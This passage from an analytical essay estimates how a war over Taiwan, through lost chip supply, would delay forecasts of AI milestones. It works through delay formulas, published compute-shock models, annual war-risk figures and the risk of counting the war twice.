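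The cruder method multiplies 50% by the 66% chance of five years without war, which gives 33%. This is too low even if a war would stop AI for good, because it also counts wars that start after AI has arrived. The right answer under that assumption would be 41%.

### Near and distant milestones

The further away AI is, the longer the expected delay from a war. Take the illustrative 8% annual risk and three-year delay. If AI would arrive in exactly 1.5 years in peacetime, the chance that a war comes first is 1 − 0.92^1.5, or 11.8%. Multiplying by three years gives an expected delay of 0.35 years, averaged over the cases with and without a war. If AI would arrive in 7 years, that chance is 44.2% and the expected delay is 1.3 years.

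If the annual risk of war is 3%, the chance of a war before the near date is 4.5%, and the expected delay is 0.13 years. For the distant date, the chance is 19.2% and the expected delay is 0.58 years.

A published forecast can replace these invented dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) bases its forecast on current rates of compute growth, so its date is for peacetime. The middle of 2032 is about 5.5 years away. If the chance of war is 8% a year, the chance of a war before then is 37%, which adds an expected 1.1 years to the forecast. At 3% a year, the chance is 15% and the expected delay is 0.5 years.

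### A war just before the milestone

A fixed three-year delay can't be right for every war, because a war just before the milestone has little work left to slow.

Suppose instead that a war freezes the amount of compute, so that progress runs at half speed for L years and then returns to normal. Let r be the years of normal progress that remain when the war starts. If r is less than L/2, developers finish during the shortage. The work takes them 2r years instead of r, so the delay is r. If r is larger, they make L/2 years' worth of progress during the shortage and lose the other L/2. The delay is the smaller of the two:

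D = min(r, L/2)

A six-year shortage then delays the milestone by three years if it is at least three years away when the war starts, but by only three months if it is three months away. The table compares this rule with the fixed delay.

| Annual war risk | Peacetime arrival | War comes first | Expected delay if every war costs 3 years | Expected delay with half speed for 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
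| 8% | 1.5 years | 11.8% | 0.35 years | 0.09 years |
| 8% | 7 years | 44.2% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 3% | 1.5 years | 4.5% | 0.13 years | 0.03 years |
| 3% | 7 years | 19.2% | 0.58 years | 0.46 years |

The expected delay falls by about three-quarters for the near milestone, to roughly a month at the higher risk. It falls by only about a fifth for the distant milestone, because most wars would still start more than three years before it.

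### Is half speed realistic?

Half speed is a reasonable guess for the start of a shortage. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms. With compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, algorithms supply about 45% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress would continue for a while if compute stopped growing, but it would gradually slow.

In a version of their model that includes researchers' labour, Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth slows the growth of AI's time horizon by about 45%. The effect is proportional in that version, so stopping compute growth would eventually slow time-horizon growth by about 90%.

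For any speed s, measured as a fraction of normal, the delay is the smaller of r × (1/s − 1) and L × (1 − s). The table shows the results for a six-year shortage.

| Speed during the shortage | 3 months of work left | 1 year left | 5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| A quarter | 9 months | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| A tenth | 2.3 years | 5.4 years | 5.4 years |

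The bottom-left figure is unlikely to apply, because progress would fall to a tenth only after years of frozen compute, and a project with three months of work left would finish long before that. The top row is the best guide for a war close to the milestone, and a lower row is probably more accurate if the milestone is distant.

All of these delay estimates also depend on the assumption that extra compute stays as useful as it has been. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the returns to compute gradually diminish. In that version, the slowdown in OpenAI's spending delayed an AI able to complete week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. The delay from a war that cut compute growth could be similarly sensitive to this assumption.

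### Compute shocks in published models

Nobody seems to have published a full timeline forecast that includes a Taiwan war, but several people have added a sudden loss of compute to an existing model.

One of the developers of the AI Futures Model described such a test in a forum comment. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model's date for an automated coder was 2030. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039, so three years of work took twelve, a quarter of the normal speed. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, the date moved only to March 2031, and about 1.2 years of work took 2.2, slightly more than half the normal speed. According to the developer, a halt affects new compute but not the existing stock, so it takes time to have its full effect.

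Freezing growth also lengthened the model's gap between the automated coder and superintelligence. The gap was normally 1.3 years, but it rose to four if growth froze in 2029 and to well over five if it froze in 2027. A war over Taiwan would slow growth less than a complete freeze, since fabs elsewhere would keep adding some chips, but a forecast that stops at the automated coder would miss much of the delay.

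*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* gives a milder slowdown, partly because American chip supply recovers quickly in its simulation. With a war in March 2026 and no pooling of American compute, 22 months of remaining work take 34 months, which is about 65% of normal speed.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a forum post from July 2026, is a more systematic attempt. It estimates how much a country could delay a rival's superintelligence by attacking its compute. The model takes the growth of the world's compute from Dean's forecast and the rate of software progress from the AI Futures Project. It then removes the destroyed compute and calculates how much later each country reaches a given level of effective compute.

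Destroying existing data centres had little effect, even when the attacker eliminated 90% of a country's compute, because new chips soon replaced the losses. Attacking the fabs of TSMC and of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Attacking fabs worked best years before the milestone, because closer to it the defender had already installed most of the compute it needed. This matches the simple rule, in which D shrinks along with r.

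The post's overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. In all of its scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of three years or less. In a comment elsewhere, its author reported a wider range for one severe case, in which the leading company lost 90% of its present and future compute and the attacker also hit the supply chain. The delay in that case was about 7.5 years for an early attack and six months for one just before superintelligence.

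Government action could cancel much of this delay. The author also modelled a government that gives nine-tenths of the country's surviving and future compute to its leading company, which uses all of it for research. That nearly cancelled the delay from a combined attack on data centres and fabs. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the company could end up with more compute than before. The author warns that China could mistakenly cause this by blockading Taiwan. D in the formula would then be negative, so a war would bring the milestone forward.

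These results come from a model of deliberate strikes, which differ from a war over Taiwan in two ways. The supply-chain attack destroys SMIC's fabs as well as TSMC's, whereas a war might spare SMIC's. The author also assumes that the defender keeps paying for new data centres, though private investors would probably be reluctant to fund more potential targets.

### Why sudden shocks are hard to model

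Standard timeline models were built for gradual change. Many calculate effective compute as C × S, where C is all the training compute a company has used so far and S is the efficiency of its current software. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a forum post based on the AI Futures Model, explains why this formula works badly when a company suddenly loses nine-tenths of its compute.

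One option is to divide C by ten. The company's best AI then instantly becomes much less capable, as if it had forgotten most of its training, so the model exaggerates the slowdown. The other option is to keep C at its current value and let it grow more slowly from there. But each new algorithm then makes all past training more valuable, including runs that finished years earlier. In reality, a company has to use compute to train an AI with a new method, so the model understates the slowdown.

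The post avoids both problems by multiplying software efficiency by the compute in use at each moment and adding up the results over time. A tenfold cut in compute first slows progress tenfold. Progress then partly recovers as software improves, so the period after the cut takes a median of about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, the factor is about five. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

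The sixfold figure compares a company that loses nine-tenths of its compute with one whose compute stops growing. A halt at TSMC would leave existing data centres running, so the figure is not an estimate for an ordinary Taiwan war. It would be relevant to a war in which the two sides also destroyed each other's data centres. The second modelling problem, however, does apply to a chip shortage. If the developer's test used the older C × S form, as its 2030 date suggests, the true delays from a freeze could be longer than the model showed.

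### Wars and derailments on one scale

Forecasts of war cover periods from one year to several decades, so comparing them requires a common scale. A probability P of war over n years corresponds to a constant annual risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gave a 30% chance that war derails transformative AGI, or about 1.8% a year over 20 years. Prediction markets in 2026 implied a 9–11% chance each year that Taiwan is invaded, at least five times as high. Because the first figure is for a war that derails AGI and the second is for an invasion of Taiwan, most of the gap need not reflect disagreement about China.

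A derailment requires a war and a missed deadline. In their full essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by the end of 2042 at 40%, or about 2.5% a year, with most of the risk coming from Taiwan. They gave such a war about a 75% chance of pushing AGI past the deadline, which makes the chance of derailment about 30% (0.4 × 0.75). Sanders later remarked that the chance of a miss was even, which would imply a 60% chance of war, but the essay's figure is 40%.

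Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate on several forecasts available in 2023. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. In three polls of international relations experts, an average of 8% had predicted military conflict within a year. They tried treating that share as a probability, though it shows how many experts expected a war, not how likely each expert thought it was.

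| Estimate | Event | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | War that pushes transformative AGI past 2042 | 1.8% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Severe war, mostly over Taiwan | 2.5% |
| Six superforecasters, 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths | 3% |
| Crowd forecast cited by McGuire and Ottinger | Invasion | 4.5% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | 5% |
| Polls of international relations experts | Military conflict | 8% |
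| Prediction markets, 2026 | Invasion | 9–11% |

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes slightly higher market prices, 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Counting from the start of 2026, both imply a risk of 11–12% a year. The author thought the 22% price was a bit high and had bet against it.

The illustrative rates of 3% and 8% therefore both fall within the range of published estimates. What a forecaster can't do is put the 1.8% into the formula as the risk of war. That figure already includes the chance that the delay matters, so the formula would count the delay twice and make the war look too mild. The opposite mistake is to treat every invasion as a derailment. At 10% a year, the chance of an invasion within 20 years is 88%. With a 75% chance of a miss, the chance of derailment is 66%, which is high but clearly lower. (Market prices that cover only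 the next few years are also a weak basis for a 20-year forecast.)

In their derailment estimates, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assumed that AGI would most probably arrive near the end of their 20-year period. They advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to reduce the estimates substantially.

### Does AI progress change the risk of war?

The worked examples assume the risk of war doesn't depend on how close AI is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought progress toward AGI would raise the risk, because a country that saw a rival approaching AGI might fear for its economy and its army. Lawfare, a website about national security law and policy, describes a similar danger. It's unclear whether China's leaders believe AGI is near, but if they came to think the United States was close to a breakthrough and their own efforts were inadequate, they could look for ways to slow American progress.

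One argument against invading is that an invader would gain little by capturing TSMC's fabs. According to War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, no country can control the whole chip supply chain. The fabs need machines from the Netherlands and Japan, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States, among other things. If AI makes chips more valuable, China also has more to lose from a war that stops their production. But a government that wants to deny chips to a rival, rather than use the fabs itself, can succeed by breaking the supply chain.

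Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own adjustment for this was modest. Without considering AI, they leaned towards a 30% chance of an attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war. Their final figure for the chance of at least one was 40%. If the two were independent, the chance without AI would already be 37%, and the adjustment would be three points. If every global war included an attack on Taiwan, the chance without AI would be 30%, and the adjustment would be ten points. They describe the adjustment as substantial, which fits the second case better.

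Even a large increase in the risk of war might have little effect on the date of AI if the increase came late. Suppose a milestone is 7 years away and the risk is 3% a year. Raising the risk to 20% in the final year raises the chance of a war before the milestone from 19% to 33%. If a war halves the speed of progress for six years, the expected delay rises only from 0.46 to 0.54 years, because the additional wars start when little work is left. A forecaster who assumed that any war causes a fixed three-year delay would wrongly find an increase from 0.58 to 1.0 years.

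A forecaster who expects AI to provoke a war should therefore use a risk of war that rises as the milestone approaches and a delay from war that shrinks. Raising the annual risk for the whole period would put many of the additional wars too early and exaggerate the delay.

### Counting the war twice

Forecasters often widen their range of dates to allow for things their model leaves out. If that allowance already includes a war, adding a separate war term counts the risk twice. Suppose the risk of war lowers the chance of AI by some year from 60% to 54%. A reader who mistakes the 54% for a peacetime forecast and reduces it by the same proportion gets about 49%.

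The possible error is large compared with the adjustments forecasters make. In December 2025, Lifland's adjustment for everything outside the AI Futures Project's model was about a year and a half. With an 8% annual war risk and a three-year delay, a separate war term would add one year to the expected wait for a milestone five years away. Lifland did not mention a war, so the two adjustments may not overlap, but the category "unknown model limitations" is broad enough to include one.

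The AI Futures Project already includes a peacetime slowdown in compute growth, which can cause a less obvious kind of double counting. A company that can't get chips because of a war isn't also held back by a lack of electricity to run them. The forecaster should therefore measure the war's delay from the slower peacetime path. Measuring it from the historical trend and adding it to a date that already includes the slowdown would count some of the lost growth twice.

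Slower peacetime progress also leaves more time for a war to break out. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. It calculates that this would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. If an AI milestone needed such a cluster and the chance of war were 8% a year, the delay would raise the chance of war coming first from about 25% to 51%.

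To avoid these errors, a forecaster can first estimate peacetime dates that account for all the ordinary limits on growth, then add the war last. Someone who has only an all-things-considered forecast, such as a Metaculus date for AGI, should not add a war term without knowing how much of the war risk the forecast already includes.

### When the war can be left out

Leaving out the war matters little when the milestone is very close. For AI that would arrive in 1.5 years, the expected delay under the half-speed rule is about a month if the chance of war is 8% a year, and less than two weeks if it is 3%. Either delay is smaller than the error in most timeline models.

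Leaving war out of the model also does little harm when the deadline is much later than AI's likely arrival date. If AI would almost certainly arrive by 2040 in peacetime, a three-year delay hardly affects the chance that it arrives by 2060. A forecast that clearly assumes peace is also safe to use for comparing peacetime policies, such as different levels of research spending.

Leaving war out of a model misleads most when AI is likely to arrive several years from now and shortly before the deadline. Suppose a milestone would arrive in exactly 7 years in peacetime and the deadline is 8 years away, so that without a war it is certain to arrive in time. Under the half-speed rule, a war that starts in the first 6 years delays the milestone by more than a year, and it misses the deadline. With an 8% annual risk of war, the chance of this is 39%, so the forecast falls from 100% to 61%. That drop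 is much larger than the expected delay of 1.1 years would suggest.

Readers can't make this correction when a forecaster publishes only a median, because the formula requires the probability that AI would arrive in the last few years before the deadline. If forecasters published the probability of AI arriving in each year without a war, readers could add their own estimates of the risk of war and the length of the delay.
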